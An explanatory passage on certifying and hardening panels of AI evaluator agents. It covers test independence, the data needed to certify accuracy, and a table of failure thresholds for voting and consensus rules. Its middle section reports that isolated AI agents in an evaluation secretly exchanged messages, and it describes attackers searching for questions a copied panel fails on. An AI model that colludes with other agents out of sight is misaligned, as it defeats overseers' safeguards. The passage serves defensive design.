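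The tests must also be independent. If 300 questions come from 30 documents, and each document misleads either the whole panel or none of it, the designer has only 30 independent tests and a limit of about 10%. The panel tested must also be the one in use, since a new model or a changed prompt can introduce an error that the old panel didn't have.

Certifying subtler properties takes even more data. Lago and colleagues simulated a panel that reliably matched its population's decision on 70% of proposed answers, and tried to certify that the figure was at least 60%. Their method succeeded in at most about 10% of attempts with 500 answers and 1,500 evaluator runs, and in about 95% with 2,000 answers and 3,000 runs. None of these simulations produced a false claim, so a failure to certify may just mean that the test was too small.

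These limits describe the average over the kind of questions in the test, so they don't apply when an attacker chooses the questions. The attacker needs only one question on which the panel fails. If the joint failure rate is 1%, somebody with a copy of the panel finds such a question after about 100 random attempts, and can then submit it as often as they like. At 0.1% it takes about 1,000 attempts, which may take little effort if a program submits the questions. A deliberate search is probably much faster. The test result is therefore useful for a panel that reads ordinary invoices, but it provides almost no assurance about invoices written by an attacker.

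### Keeping members apart

Independent votes also require that members can't influence one another before voting. In a panel of five agents who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94.2% of the time if they vote independently, but only 80% of the time if the other four copy the first, even though the server then records a unanimous vote.

Some systems hide the votes until everyone has cast one. UMA does this with a *commit–reveal* scheme, in which voters submit a sealed vote that they can't change and open it later. This stops voters from copying the running total, but they can still coordinate through other channels. Operators may not know that such a channel exists. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had exchanged messages.

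### What each threshold needs

The table lists the main rules and the failure each threshold excludes. Unless otherwise noted, corrupted members may behave in any way the rule physically allows. Every threshold holds only if the operator can count members or their weight, and f stays below its limit until the decision is final.

| Rule | Failure threshold | Failure it excludes | Further conditions |
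|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality vote | 1/2 | A wrong winner when all honest members are right | Trusted counter, every honest member votes |
| Majority vote with honest accuracy p, two answers | (2p − 1)/(2p) | A wrong result in a large panel, except with small probability | Trusted counter, full turnout, independent errors |
| Quorum of q out of n | q/n for false approval, (n − q + 1)/n for blocking | A result that all honest members oppose | Trusted counter, every honest member votes correctly |
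| Borda count with m options | 1/m | Defeat of an option that all honest members rank first | Trusted counter, fixed list of options |
| Agreement without signatures, or without reliable deadlines | 1/3 | Contradictory decisions, or rejection of a value all honest members started with | Known senders, a well-connected network, messages that eventually arrive on time |
| Agreement with crashes only, no reliable deadlines | 1/2 | The same | No false messages, messages that eventually arrive on time |
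| Consensus with signatures and deadlines | 1/2 | The same | Secure keys, every message on time |
| Broadcast with signatures and deadlines | None below 1 | Honest members recording different values from one sender | Secure keys, every message on time, f + 1 rounds |
| Strong consensus with m possible values, unsigned messages | 1/max(3, m) | A decision that no honest member proposed | Known senders, every message on time |
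| Median | 1/2 | A result outside the honest range | Trusted counter, a reply from every honest member |
| Repeated averaging after trimming | 1/3 | Honest values that stay apart or leave their original range | Everyone linked to everyone, the filter set to at least the true f |
| Local trimming in a sparse network | No single ratio | The same | A sufficiently robust network, a correct limit on corrupted members or neighbours |
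| Random panel with a majority vote | 1/2 of the population, with a margin that depends on panel size | A corrupted majority, except with the binomial probability | A draw the attacker can't influence, no corruption after the draw |
| Proof of work | 1/2 of the computing power | A rewritten history, except with small probability | Fast communication, enough blocks after each payment, no large reserve of rentable power |
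| Round-robin text (RRMaj) | R/(R + D), on average only | A text that gets worse in expectation | Trusted coordinator, answers that honest members can check |
| List of all answers with at least (1 − ρ)n votes | None below 1 | A list without the correct answer | Known limit on ρ, honest members right, a trusted way to choose from the list |
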